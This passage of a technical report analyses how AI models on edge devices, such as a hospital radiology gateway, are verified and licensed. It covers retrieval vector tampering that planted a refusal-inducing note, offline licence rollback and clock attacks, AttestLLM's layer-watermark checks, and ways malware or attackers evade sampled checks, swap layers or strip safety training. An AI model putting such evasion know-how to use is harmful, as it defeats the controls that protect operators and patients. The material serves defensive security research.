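They applied it to questions from SQuAD 2.0, a standard reading-comprehension dataset, for which an honest search ranked the right passage first. The median margin was 5.2° with one embedding model and 7.4° with the other. Even a cosine tolerance of 0.999 allows a turn of 2.6°, which exposes 24.6% and 16.8% of the questions, respectively. A looser tolerance of 25.3°, based on the errors of a compressed embedding model, exposes 100% and 98.4%.

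In a test on the Raspberry Pi, a small language model answered 100 questions. The attack added a note stating that the requested information was not in the collection, with a vector chosen to bring the note into the prompt:

| Condition | Note reached the model | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 75% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance of 2.6° | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance of 25.3° | 94% | 39% | 50% |

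The strict tolerance did much better here than one might expect from the margin law, because bringing one unrelated note into the prompt is harder than swapping two similar passages.

The simplest remedy is for the device to discard the publisher's vectors and compute its own. The Raspberry Pi took 72.9 seconds to compute the vectors for the whole collection with a small embedding model.

Many databases store vectors as compressed codes, and a check that tolerates the compression errors can be too loose to catch tampering. In a test on 57,638 documents, 60 altered vectors all passed such a check, and a quarter of them put the attacker's document first. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis suggest comparing the codes instead. The verifier computes its own code from the text and accepts a different code from the publisher only if rounding could explain the difference. It then replaces the publisher's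 code with its own. This method accepted every unaltered vector on three hardware platforms and blocked all 60 altered ones.

Checking eight passages a second slowed the language model by 23% to 31%, so the gateway should check new packages while the model is idle. The on-device tests used one type of board and one language model, and a company that develops software in this area funded the work. The basic weakness doesn't depend on those results, because a signature over two files can't show that one matches the other.

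### Installed, run and effective

A matching policy hash shows that the right file is on the device, but not that the software enforces it. KNOX has this gap. Its signed manifest lists the system calls that a request permits, but the hardware evidence covers the virtual machine as it was at launch, before the filters for that request exist. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence can't confirm that anyone installed the filters. They suggest adding the filters to a measurement that the machine can update while it runs, but they haven't built this.

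Evidence that a policy ran has to come from the run itself, as VECODI's proof of execution and KNOX's signed node for each check do. Such evidence shows that approved code made a decision about a particular action, but the decision can still be wrong. When KNOX used Google's Gemma model as the executor, the privacy judge blocked only 81.8% of the disclosures that broke the rules. Each disclosure it missed would have a valid record showing that the approved judge considered the action under the right law and permitted it. With the other two executors, the judge blocked every disclosure that broke the rules, but also 4% and 10% of those that followed them.

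Someone has to test the policy on cases with known answers to find such errors. Someone also has to decide whether the policy is acceptable, because attestation can't establish that a policy is fair or lawful, as Camargo notes. For the gateway's confidence rule, the company could compare the model's drafts with radiologists' findings. If the model is often wrong at 95% confidence, the rule will release incorrect drafts even though every hash and signature is valid.

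## How offline licences let a disconnected device run a model

ML-EAT and KNOX produce evidence for another party to verify. When the hospital's network fails, the gateway can't send that evidence or confirm that the radiology company still permits it to run the model. The company can prepare for this by issuing an offline licence, a signed permission that the gateway can check by itself for a limited time.

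### What the licence contains

Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, reduce a licence to four items: the model's identity, a budget, a period of validity and a policy. To tie the licence to one gateway and stop the hospital going back to an older one, the company would add the device's identity and a serial number. A licence for the gateway might look like this, with invented values:

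| Field | Value | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Hash of the gateway's public key | Use on a second machine |
| Model | Hash of the weights, 4f0c… | Running another version |
| Policy | Version 12 or later | Running under a withdrawn rule |
| Period | 09:00 on 6 October to 09:00 on 7 October | Use after permission lapses |
| Budget | 400 scans | Querying the model heavily enough to imitate it |
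| Serial number | 318 | Return to an earlier licence |

The company signs the whole list with a private key that never leaves its premises. The gateway holds only the matching public key, so a technician who takes the gateway apart can't sign new licences. The public key has to be in read-only memory or fuses, because a technician who could replace it with their own could sign licences that the gateway would accept.

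The gateway must be able to start without the company's help, so the key that decrypts the model is already on the device. The secure world seals this key, which means that it encrypts the key in a way that only the approved software can reverse. Before each session, that software does the following:

1. It verifies the licence's signature.
2. It compares the device, model and policy with those in the licence.
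3. It confirms that the serial number is no lower than the highest one it has accepted.
4. It checks the time and the remaining budget.
5. It records the new session, then unseals the key and decrypts the model.

### Three designs on paper

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a licence for distributing model weights to personal computers and office workstations. The device registers once by sending an attestation report to the model vendor. The vendor's server checks the report and returns a token containing the decryption key, encrypted so that only that device's TEE can read it. Someone who copies the encrypted weights to another machine can't use them without the key, and the token won't work there because it names the original hardware.

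The token Vinjam and Narukulla describe has no expiry date, usage budget or means of revocation, so one successful registration would permit use indefinitely. They also count a Trusted Platform Module as a suitable TEE, which can store keys but can't run a model. The decrypted weights would therefore end up in ordinary memory, where an administrator could copy them. TEEs and their attestation reports already exist in commercial products, but the licensing system is only a proposal.

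The licence in *Resourced Authority* includes an expiry date and a budget. The paper separates a slow governance loop, which runs online once per licence period, from a fast enforcement loop, which runs on the device at every inference. In the slow loop, people affected by an AI agent spend a special currency for or against letting it run. The mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, which favours many small contributions over a few large ones. Five supporters who give 4 units each produce (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One opponent who gives 36 units produces only 36, although the supporters spent just 20 in total. If the supporters' lead is large enough, the authority signs a licence. Its budget grows with the lead, up to a safety limit that no contribution can raise.

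In the fast loop, a governor on the chip subtracts each inference from the budget and halts the device when the budget or the period runs out. Chandra and colleagues insist that no inference may depend on reaching the governance layer, and that the budget must use something hardware can count, such as tokens, running time or tool calls. The radiology company could use the same two loops without the voting, with its ordinary licensing office as the slow loop.

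The paper is a formal model with proofs about incentives. It describes the enforcement hardware as already prototyped, which seems overstated, because *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms for metering computation.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the check into the circuits of data-centre chips. Thousands of small security blocks, scattered across the chip, would each control an essential operation, such as routing data. A block generates a random nonce and sends it to an authoriser, who signs a licence for that nonce alone. The block verifies the signature and adds to its allowance, a number that falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the operation that the block controls stops.

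The allowance is measured in operations, so the block needs no clock. It also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so nobody can restore an old value by restarting. But a chip that lost power during a network outage would stay unusable until someone sent out its nonces and brought back licences. Petrie suggests using satellite links or physical storage devices in such emergencies.

Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly 0.5% of the transistors in an NVIDIA H100. Compact signature-checking circuits and suitable random number generators exist, but the complete block is only a design. Ansari thinks the transistor budget is tight once engineers add defences against side-channel attacks and voltage glitches.

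Petrie's design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. An attacker who spends months defeating one chip gains the use of only that chip, so the design can tolerate a few losses. The radiology company can't, because an attacker who extracts the weights from one gateway can copy them to any number of machines.

### Old licences, copied disks and stopped clocks

Like VECODI's permissions, a licence still has a valid signature after the company replaces it. If the company replaces licence 318 with licence 319, which allows only 50 scans, a technician can put back a copy of 318. The gateway therefore has to record that it has accepted 319. If it stores that record on its disk, the technician can erase it by restoring an earlier copy of the disk.

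A monotonic counter, a number in protected hardware that can only increase, prevents the gateway from accepting an old record restored from a backup. The secure world keeps an authenticated record of the latest serial number and the scans used, and stamps it with the counter's value. Suppose both stand at 57. To begin a session, the secure world writes a record stamped 58, raises the counter to 58 and only then runs the model. If a technician later restores a copy of the disk made before the session, the record is at 57 and the counter is at 58, so the gateway will not start.

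A power cut between the two writes also leaves the numbers mismatched. If the gateway accepts a mismatch, a technician may be able to cause one deliberately and undo a step. If the gateway rejects it, a hospital that loses power at that moment can't use its model until the company repairs the record.

Counters can wear out, as VECODI's usage counter does, and some lose their count when a backup battery dies. A counter that returns to zero won't match the current record, but it will match a copy of the disk from the gateway's first day. The company can keep the model's key in the same hardware as the counter, so that whatever destroys the counter also destroys the key. Petrie offers a more durable option for blocks that don't use random nonces. Each accepted licence permanently changes one antifuse, a one-way switch in the chip, and 2,000 antifuses would cover daily licences for five years.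 But changing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker might disable that supply.

A copy of the disk is useless on a second gateway if only the first gateway's TEE can unseal the key. It is harder to prevent someone from running two copies of the protected program on the same gateway, where each could start from a record with 50 scans left. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites two research prototypes that address parts of this problem. TALOS blocks cloning by tying each running instance of a program to a single identity. Keyfort adds protected timekeeping, rollback protection and secure updates to Keystone, a TEE for RISC-V processors. These additions add about 750 lines of code to the TCB, and an update interrupts service for 10 ms.

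Enforcing the licence's period requires a clock, and many TEEs don't have their own. If the gateway relies on Linux for the time, a technician can keep setting it back to the morning of 6 October. The secure world can refuse any time earlier than the latest one in its record, but the technician can still stop the clock from advancing.

A better method is for the device to get a signed time from the company's server at each renewal, with a nonce to prevent replay, and to measure the hours since then with a timer that only the secure world controls. If that timer stops when the power is off, a hospital that runs the gateway for eight hours a day can use a 24-hour licence for three days. A protected clock with its own battery keeps counting while the power is off, until the battery fails. Without such a clock, the company can either require a new licence after every restart, as in Petrie's design,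 or accept that the licence limits hours of operation rather than elapsed time.

### Choosing how long a licence lasts

The company can't send a revocation to an offline gateway, so a hospital that wants to keep using the model can avoid revocation by unplugging the network cable. The company can then only stop issuing licences and wait for the current one to expire.

Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and the gateway fetches the next one just as the old one expires. If the company revokes permission at a random moment, the current licence has anywhere from 0 to 24 hours left, with every value equally likely. The gateway therefore keeps running the model for 12 hours on average after revocation, and 24 at most.

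Suppose an honest hospital loses its connection for 36 hours. Even if the gateway renewed its licence just before the fault, the model stops after 24 hours and is off for the remaining 12. If the licence was about to expire, the model is off for the whole 36 hours, and the average across cases is 24 hours off.

For a licence of L hours, a revoked gateway runs for L/2 hours on average. An outage of D hours costs an honest hospital, on average,

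D − L/2 hours if L ≤ D

D²/(2L) hours if L > D

These are the results for an outage of 36 hours:

| Licence | Average use after revocation | Longest use after revocation | Average time the honest gateway is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 hours | 1 hour | 35.5 hours |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| 3 days | 36 hours | 72 hours | 9 hours |
| 7 days | 84 hours | 168 hours | 3.9 hours |

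To choose between them, the company has to decide how bad each harm is and how often it will occur. Let r be the harm that outages cause per hour of lost service, multiplied by their number, divided by the same product for revocations. If r is greater than 1, the total harm is smallest when

L = D√r

If an hour of lost service is as bad as an hour of unauthorised use, and the company expects four outages for every revocation, r is 4 and the best licence lasts 72 hours. If r is less than 1, the best licence is the shortest possible, which amounts to requiring a connection. Real outages vary in length, so the company would need the hospital's network records to calculate the best length properly. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time for repairs.

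The gateway could also renew early. If it fetched a new 24-hour licence every hour, it would start any outage with at least 23 hours left, and the hospital would lose at most 13 hours of service in the 36-hour outage. But a revoked gateway would also have at least 23 hours left, so its average use after revocation would rise from 12 hours to 23.5. The company could limit the damage by capping the number of scans each licence allows. A gateway that normally processes 300 scans a day could hold a three-day licence for 1,000 scans. If revoked, it could still run for three days, but it could not analyse a stolen archive of 100,000 images.

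### When the licence runs out

A system fails closed if it stops when it can't confirm permission, and fails open if it carries on. When the hospital gateway fails closed, the scanners still work and radiologists can read the images themselves. But if the department relies on the model to move suspected strokes to the front of the queue, and the model stops without warning, an urgent scan may wait behind less urgent ones. The gateway should warn staff hours before its licence expires and show clearly when the model is off.

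An abrupt stop is more dangerous if the model controls treatment. An insulin pump would need a safe way to continue, such as a fixed dosing schedule that requires no licence. Petrie's blocks would be risky here without a further safeguard, because a partly disabled AI chip can produce faulty results. Gomes notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, in its guidance, asks manufacturers of medical software for a documented risk assessment, and the choice between failing open and failing closed belongs in it.

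How a device should respond to a failed check depends largely on why the check failed. A licence that expires during a network outage is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A forged signature or an altered model is a good reason to stop at once. So is a revocation that the company issued because the model was missing tumours, since letting the model keep running would put patients at risk.

A grace period after a licence expires also gives a thief more time. With a 24-hour licence and 48 hours of grace, anyone who unplugs the gateway can run the model for up to 72 hours. The grace period is only useful if it permits less than the licence did. Gomes proposes that a missed check-in should restrict a device's capabilities without shutting it down. The gateway could, for example, accept only scans that a doctor has marked as emergencies. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND in which a graphics processor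 with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, an analysis that usually takes a minute would take an hour and forty minutes, which is too slow for an emergency.

Failing closed does less harm for a consumer assistant on a phone. An assistant that stops working on a long flight is an annoyance, and the phone could switch to a smaller model that needs no licence. But some people depend on these assistants. A blind person, for example, may use one to read street signs. A company that can't identify these users should give everyone a longer licence or a fallback model.

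### Who signs, and who hears a complaint

Whoever holds the signing key decides which gateways may run the model, regardless of the contract. Chandra and colleagues suggest dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an escrow agent. If the radiology company goes bankrupt and its server shuts down, the hospital's gateways will stop running the model when their current licences end, unless somebody else can sign new ones.

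An attacker can steal the signing key and issue unlimited licences, or destroy every copy of it and permanently disable all the devices. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, storing the key in protected hardware, and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from one theft. Limiting the damage is particularly important when the public key is part of the circuit, because nobody can replace it after manufacture.

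These designs offer little help to a user whom the device wrongly refuses. Petrie treats the decision to authorise as outside the paper's scope. Chandra and colleagues want a halt to be a pause with a review and due process, and they let people challenge a finding of harm and appeal to a slower, more trusted body. Yet in their design the chip halts as soon as the licence expires, before any review. Gomes would give disputes to regional authorities, which might settle a disagreement between a company and a country but would be slow for a hospital with patients waiting.

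The hospital needs an answer within minutes, possibly while its network is down. The gateway should at least display the reason for the refusal, because the hospital can correct a wrong clock itself but can't reverse a revocation. The company could also leave the hospital a few emergency licences, each valid for 12 hours and usable once, and review every use afterwards. A dishonest hospital could use them after a revocation, so three licences would allow 36 hours of unauthorised use.

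### What the company learns from a renewal

A company that renews licences every day could collect far more data than it needs each time. The slow loop requires only the gateway's identity, its evidence and the number of scans used, not images or diagnoses.

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that misuse of an AI system can be prevented without reading people's conversations with it. The post was published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team as part of a fellowship there, and does not necessarily reflect the institute's views. Gloria Z proposes enforcing the rules on the inference process itself. Every query would have to pass through access controls, safety filters and usage logging, and an auditor would use attestation to confirm that this code was running. For instance, a service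 could check a user's age through a proof from an outside identity checker that reveals nothing else about the user.

The argument is about data centres, but it applies well to a disconnected device, because the gateway can enforce a rule on an image that never leaves the hospital. Gloria Z also describes its limits. The code must do what the auditor thinks it does, and the measurement must cover every setting that affects it. Attesting one virtual machine doesn't reveal whether a second one on the same computer skips the filters. In a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors, hiding 1% of the capacity could be enough to reach the compute limit in MIRI's proposed treaty in about 100 days. Everyone also has to trust the chip manufacturers, who could sign false evidence.

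Even a minimal renewal reveals some information. The company would learn how busy the department is from the timing and the scan count, and a phone that renewed its licence every hour would reveal when its owner was online. Longer licences reveal less, which is another reason to avoid very short ones.

### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's taxonomy, from April 2026, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. Its scale has four levels: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D (plausible, but without a working prototype) and speculative. In September, *Beyond Training*, by the same author, applied a similar scale to inference at large commercial providers. The two sets of ratings differ sharply for mechanisms with similar names:

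| Mechanism | April: hardware | September: commercial providers |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation in a TEE | Requires R&D for governance of AI accelerators | Near-term |
| Licensing | Requires R&D if the chip enforces it | Deployable |
| Off-switch | Requires R&D | Deployable |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative | Not a separate entry |
| Remote attestation with renewable licences | Near-term on commercial TEEs; requires R&D against strong attackers | Not a separate entry |

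The September ratings for licensing and off-switches apply to a provider that runs the model on its own servers. Such a provider can suspend a customer by refusing to answer requests, as companies already do. The radiology company cannot do this to a gateway in somebody else's building, so the April ratings are the better guide to offline licences. *Beyond Training* does not rate local and consumer hardware separately, but treats it as a gap in the coverage of the other ratings. Both sets of ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of the September ratings and agreed exactly on five.

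Ansari is cautious about edge devices because security that holds in a data centre may not hold in a device that an attacker can take home, and systematic tests continue to find design flaws and crashes in TEEs based on TrustZone. Ansari thinks Arm's CCA might be useful for monitoring inference at the edge. Ansari also cites an estimate that new hardware for governance would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips were in use.

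Imperfect protection can still be useful. A hospital trying to avoid a licence fee would probably look for a weakness in the firmware or the licence check, and existing techniques such as secure boot can block many of these attacks. Ansari's standard for such an attacker is that cheating should cost more than complying. By that standard, an offline licence on a well-designed gateway could be good enough for a model with a modest annual fee, but inadequate for one that a rival would pay millions to copy.

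### Published weights and hardware that performs no check

The radiology company's licence works because the company can withhold the key to its model. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot control access this way, because anyone can download them and, as Ansari notes, nobody can recall or patch the copies.

Gomes argues that governments should control the hardware such models run on, instead of restricting their release. New chips would carry licences that they could verify offline and would have to renew periodically. Restricting release, in Gomes's view, would push users towards smuggled chips and unsupervised services, and would cut off countries that can't afford to train their own models. It also wouldn't stop people from undoing a model's safety training. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model through OpenAI's own paid service, using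 as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20.

People can avoid licence checks by running published weights on hardware that doesn't perform them. Gomes accepts that older data-centre chips will remain in use for years, and compares the transition to the gradual ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If every new accelerator enforced licences, the uncontrolled share would shrink as old chips wore out. This argument is reasonable for the largest models, which need many recent accelerators, but much weaker for small ones. Gomes cites free tools that run compressed models on ordinary consumer computers, which will be able to run today's small models for as long as they work.

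The proposed rules would also leave the removal of a model's safety training unlogged, although that attack is part of the reason for proposing them. Chips would have to log a training run only above a certain amount of computation, and removing safety training takes far less.

A hardware licence can protect a secret model on an edge device, or limit what that device will run, but it can't stop someone from running a published model on an old laptop. An organisation that receives results can, however, set its own conditions for accepting them. A hospital's record system, for example, could accept a diagnosis only if a licensed gateway had signed it. A doctor could still run another model on a laptop, but its output wouldn't enter the patient's file as a verified result.

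## How AttestLLM checks a language model while it runs

An offline licence identifies the radiology company's model by a hash of its weights, so the gateway has to hash the model before each session. This takes a fraction of a second for a small image classifier, but it can take longer for a language model that drafts reports, because the hash has to cover every weight and there may be billions.

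### Hashing billions of weights

Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds, depending on the processor and the hash function. In a public benchmark of cryptographic software, SHA-256, a common hash function, takes about 2.03 processor cycles per byte on a small computer with an Arm Cortex-A76 processor (bench.cr.yp.to, *Test results for aarch64, pi5, crypto_hash/sha224*, 2025).

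As an illustration, suppose a model has 8 billion weights of one byte each, and a single core of this type runs at 2.4 GHz. Hashing the model would take

(8 × 10⁹ bytes × 2.03 cycles per byte) ÷ (2.4 × 10⁹ cycles per second) ≈ 6.8 seconds

SHA3-256, a newer function, needs 7.80 cycles per byte on the same computer and would take 26 seconds. Neither figure includes reading the model from disk.

A hospital could accept a seven-second wait at the start of the working day, but not before every question. A large model usually sits in normal-world memory, where malware could alter it as soon as the hash is complete. A single check at the start therefore leaves a time-of-check gap that lasts the whole session.

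A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, speeds up the calculation. The device splits the model into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. The blocks don't depend on one another, so four cores could finish the example in about 1.7 seconds. Sentry does this work on a graphics processor, up to 269 times faster than Gan and Ghodsi's baseline on an ordinary processor. But on most edge devices the graphics processor is outside the TEE, so malware could falsify the result. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that when several models share the same base, a device can verify the base once and reuse the result.

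Linux has a feature called fs-verity that uses a hash tree to check files. According to *fs-verity* in the Linux kernel documentation, the system can retrieve a file's digest in the same short time whatever the file's size, because it built the tree earlier and checks each piece of the file only when a program reads it. If a piece doesn't match, the read fails. A model protected this way could start almost immediately. However, the kernel does the checking, so an attacker who controls the kernel can skip it. The check also doesn't cover weights that a program has already copied into its own memory.

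### A watermark in every layer

In *AttestLLM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a research prototype that repeatedly checks parts of a language model while it runs. They designed it for companies that sell devices with a built-in model and don't want a user or reseller to replace that model. If the gateway's manufacturer used AttestLLM, the gateway would stop any language model that lacked the manufacturer's watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights.

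A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, from the layer below and passes a new list to the layer above. AttestLLM gives every layer its own part of a secret signature made of ones and zeros. The tests used an average of 20 bits per layer, or 720 bits for a model with 36 layers.

Changing a layer's weights to carry a signature can make the model worse, especially if the layer has large activations, which tend to matter most. AttestLLM therefore assigns fewer bits to these layers. Layer i receives

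Bᵢ = B × (1/aᵢ) ÷ (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/aₙ)

Here B is the total number of bits, n is the number of layers and aᵢ is the largest activation in layer i. If three layers share 60 bits and their largest activations are 10, 20 and 20, they receive 30, 15 and 15 bits. The layers that most affect the model's answers therefore have the shortest signatures.

To embed the signature, the manufacturer runs a secret set of trigger inputs through the model. It multiplies some of each layer's activations by a secret matrix to get one number per signature bit, then adjusts the layer's weights until the numbers match the bits.

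Most models on edge devices are also quantized, meaning each weight is rounded to a value that fits in a few bits, such as four (INT4) or eight (INT8). Rounding can damage the watermark, so AttestLLM embeds it in two stages. Before quantization, ordinary training methods work because the weights can change smoothly. After quantization, the weights can only take fixed values, so the manufacturer tries small changes to estimate which ones bring the model closer to carrying the signature.

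In a test on the smallest Llama 3 model, the first stage alone left 97.19% of the bits readable, but two of the 16 layers failed the check. The second stage alone made every bit readable but reduced the quality of the model's text. Using both stages also made every bit readable and reduced the quality less.

### How the enclave checks a layer

The check runs in an enclave, a virtual machine that Android's pKVM hypervisor isolates from the rest of the system. Zhang and colleagues chose this over TrustZone because TrustZone usually has only 10 to 32 MB of secure memory, while a single layer of an eight-billion-parameter model can take up around 200 MB at INT8. The enclave has 512 MB, but unlike AgenTEE's realms, it depends on the hypervisor for isolation.

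By default, the device repeats these steps every 100 tokens:

1. It selects a few layers at random, such as four of the 36 in Qwen3-8B.
2. The enclave copies those layers from normal-world memory.
3. It runs each layer on stored activations for 16 randomly chosen trigger inputs.
4. It multiplies the results by the secret matrix and compares the bits with the layer's signature.
5. If every bit matches, the model continues. If any bit is wrong, the device stops the model.

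The stored activations let the enclave test the thirtieth layer without running the 29 below it. The enclave also copies some layers while it verifies others. In a test on Qwen3-4B at INT8, overlapping these steps and checking layers in parallel cut the added time per token from 8.9% to 6.9%.

### Results on six models

Zhang and colleagues tested AttestLLM on an eight-core Arm processor with 16 GB of memory, running Android 13. They used six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 billion to 15 billion parameters. The enclave extracted all the signature bits from every watermarked model, at both INT4 and INT8.

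Models without the watermark matched between 55.5% and 81.3% of the bits, but none of their layers passed, because a layer has to match every bit to pass. Watermarking lowered average accuracy on standard language tests by only 0.09% at INT4 and 0.15% at INT8.

The comparison was with a design that cuts the model into pieces small enough for the TEE and runs them there one after another. These are the average increases over running the model without protection:

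| | AttestLLM | Whole model inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token, INT4 | 9.3% | 472.8% |
| Time per token, INT8 | 8.3% | 626.3% |
| Energy per token, INT4 | 7.3% | 87.8% |
| Energy per token, INT8 | 7.0% | 247.2% |

An answer that normally takes one minute would take about 65 seconds with AttestLLM. Inside the TEE, it would take almost six minutes at INT4 and more than seven at INT8.

Running a model inside a TEE doesn't have to be this slow. TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, lets the secure world take over the neural processor. It slowed token generation by less than 5% once an answer had begun. The two results have different baselines, so they don't show which design is faster overall, but they make AttestLLM's speed advantage look less decisive. TZ-LLM also runs the model where the normal world can't alter it.

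Zhang and colleagues then tested whether AttestLLM would detect a modified model. They retrained an INT8 version of Llama 3 8B on a collection of toxic conversations. When they changed four of its 32 layers, those four failed the check and the other 28 passed. When they then changed all 32, every layer failed.

Even when every layer had changed, 84.84% of the signature bits were still correct. Retraining changed enough bits for each layer to fail the check, but a smaller modification might not change any.

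### The chance of missing an altered layer

The device checks only a few layers at a time, so an altered model can pass if the altered layers are not in the sample. Suppose an attacker has altered four of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B, and the device samples four. The first layer sampled is unaltered with probability 32/36. If it is, 31 of the remaining 35 are unaltered, and so on. The probability that the sample misses all the altered layers is

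(32/36) × (31/35) × (30/34) × (29/33) ≈ 0.61

In general, if a model has n layers, t of them altered, and the device samples k, the probability of evading r rounds is

P = [C(n − t, k) ÷ C(n, k)]ʳ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from n. This assumes that each round draws a new, independent random sample, that the same layers stay altered throughout, and that an altered layer always fails when sampled.

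A 1,000-token conversation has ten rounds, so four altered layers would escape detection with probability 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.007. Zhang and colleagues use this example to argue that AttestLLM will reliably catch tampering. Fewer altered layers are much harder to catch:

| Altered layers, out of 36 | One round | Ten rounds (1,000 tokens) | Forty rounds (4,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.009 |
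| 2 | 0.79 | 0.09 | Below 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.007 | Below 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.35 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |

If an attacker altered only one layer, nearly a third of 1,000-token conversations would end without AttestLLM detecting the change. One layer may be all an attacker needs to alter. In *TrustSeed*, Alsharkawy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) made GPT-2 Medium useless by flipping a single bit in its weights.

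Sampling more layers or checking more often would reduce the risk but add delay. If the device sampled eight of the 36 layers each time, one altered layer would go unsampled for ten rounds with probability (28/36)¹⁰, or about 0.08.

### Short answers and the first check

These probabilities are for long conversations, but many answers on the gateway would be shorter than 100 tokens. A model that sorts scans might write only "urgent" or "routine".

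If the device first checks the model after it has written 100 tokens, a shorter answer ends without a check. Zhang and colleagues' overview shows a check before inference begins, but if that check samples only four layers, a model with one altered layer passes it 89% of the time. Later checks help only if the device counts tokens across answers instead of restarting the count with each one.

A failed check also doesn't undo what the model has already written. The gateway could hold back each batch of text until the next check passes, but at two tokens per second, staff would wait 50 seconds to see the first 100 tokens.

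For a pre-session check, the enclave could examine every layer before the first token. If the model again writes two tokens per second, AttestLLM's average INT8 overhead of 8.3% adds about four seconds per 100 tokens. If that time grows in proportion to the number of layers, checking all 36 instead of four would take about 37 seconds. Hashing the whole model took 6.8 seconds in the earlier example, so a hash would probably be faster.

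### Whether the checked model is the one answering

Malware could keep an approved model in memory for the enclave to inspect while another model answers the user. The watermark check would then pass no matter how many layers it sampled. A device with 16 GB of memory has room for two eight-billion-parameter models at INT4, since each needs about 4 GB.

To prevent this, AttestLLM uses the hypervisor to monitor the memory pages that the operating system allocates, to ensure that the running model is the one the enclave checked. The hypervisor depends on the operating system to report changes to those pages. Under the threat model, the operating system is trusted to do so because secure boot has verified the kernel. If an attacker takes over the kernel later, the kernel may stop reporting changes.

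Trusting the operating system is risky when the suspected attackers are users and resellers, because they hold the device. AgenTEE and the TrustZone prototype from Vandenberghe and colleagues make the safer assumption that the attacker already controls the operating system.

AttestLLM also shuffles the order of the weights in memory, so an attacker would have to search for the layers they want to change. But the inference program has to locate the weights to use them, so an attacker who took control of that program could probably find them too.

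The regular timing is another weakness. If checks always come after 100 tokens, an attacker who can locate the layers could restore the originals just before each check and put the altered ones back afterwards. Choosing the layers at random doesn't prevent this, but checking at unpredictable times would make it harder. The enclave also has to choose the layers itself, or malware could offer the same unaltered ones every time. Zhang and colleagues give this job to the enclave in their security analysis but to the normal world elsewhere in the paper.

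AttestLLM guards against malware that blocks its checks. A timer in the enclave tracks when the next check is due, and if the check doesn't happen, the hypervisor halts the applications in the normal world.

An attacker could also attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the original layers' output without modifying the layers themselves. Those layers would still carry the right signature. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this attack and suggest combining AttestLLM with random changes to the memory layout and with control-flow attestation, which checks the sequence of steps a program takes.

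### A genuine watermark on altered weights

Even if the enclave checks the right model, a correct watermark doesn't prove that every weight is unchanged. A 20-bit signature has only about a million possible values, whereas a layer can have 200 million weights, so a vast number of different layers would share a signature. A change that leaves the signature intact will pass however often the enclave samples that layer.

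Alsharkawy and colleagues make a similar criticism of DeepAttest, an earlier system that puts a watermark in some of a neural network's weights. The watermark can confirm who owns the model, but an attacker could alter the other weights without detection. AttestLLM covers more of the model by marking every layer and testing each one's output, but passing its test is still closer to showing where the model came from than to showing that every weight is unchanged.

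Hashing the sampled layers would be stricter. In the earlier example, hashing four of 36 layers would take about 0.75 seconds, and any altered bit in them would change the hash. The device would need a reference hash for each layer, which a system like Sentry can produce. The probability of missing an altered layer would stay the same, because it depends on the sampling.

TrustSeed, a research prototype from Alsharkawy and colleagues, tests the whole model with a single short calculation. A server sends the device's TEE a random input and a secret seed. The TEE uses the seed to temporarily change several hundred weights, and the device runs the modified model once on the input. The TEE hashes the last layer's activations and the output probabilities, signs the hash and returns it. The server repeats the calculation with a clean copy of the model and compares the results. The seed is new each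 time, so an attacker can't prepare the answers in advance.

On two Jetson boards, TrustSeed was between 7 and 30 times faster than hashing the whole model. It detected every attack in the main tests, including one that flipped a single, carefully chosen bit. It was less reliable with random damage. When Alsharkawy and colleagues flipped the most significant bit of one random weight, the output changed only about 70% of the time. TrustSeed detected every case when they flipped seven bits.

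An attacker who intercepted the temporary changes could apply them to a clean copy of the model and return the correct hash. Like SWATT, TrustSeed relies on a time limit to expose this, so it needs a predictable device and network. The server and the gateway would also have to round every number identically, because any difference in the activations would change the hash. TrustSeed needs a connection to a server that holds a copy of the model, whereas AttestLLM can check its watermark without a network.

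## What MITRE's continuous attestation adds to a check at the start

AttestLLM checks some of a model's layers every 100 tokens, but the software around the model can also change during a session. A draft framework from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, extends repeated checks to the whole machine. How much this helps depends on what an attacker does between checks.

### How malware gets past a fresh nonce

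Suppose malware has replaced the program that passes images to the model on the hospital gateway. It could get past the morning check like this, with invented times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:59:50 | The malware is altering images |
| 09:00:00 | The company's server sends a nonce, and the malware sees it arrive because the normal world handles network traffic |
| 09:00:01 | The malware restores the approved program and hides a copy of itself in memory that the check doesn't cover |
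| 09:00:03 | The TEE measures the approved program and signs the result with the nonce |
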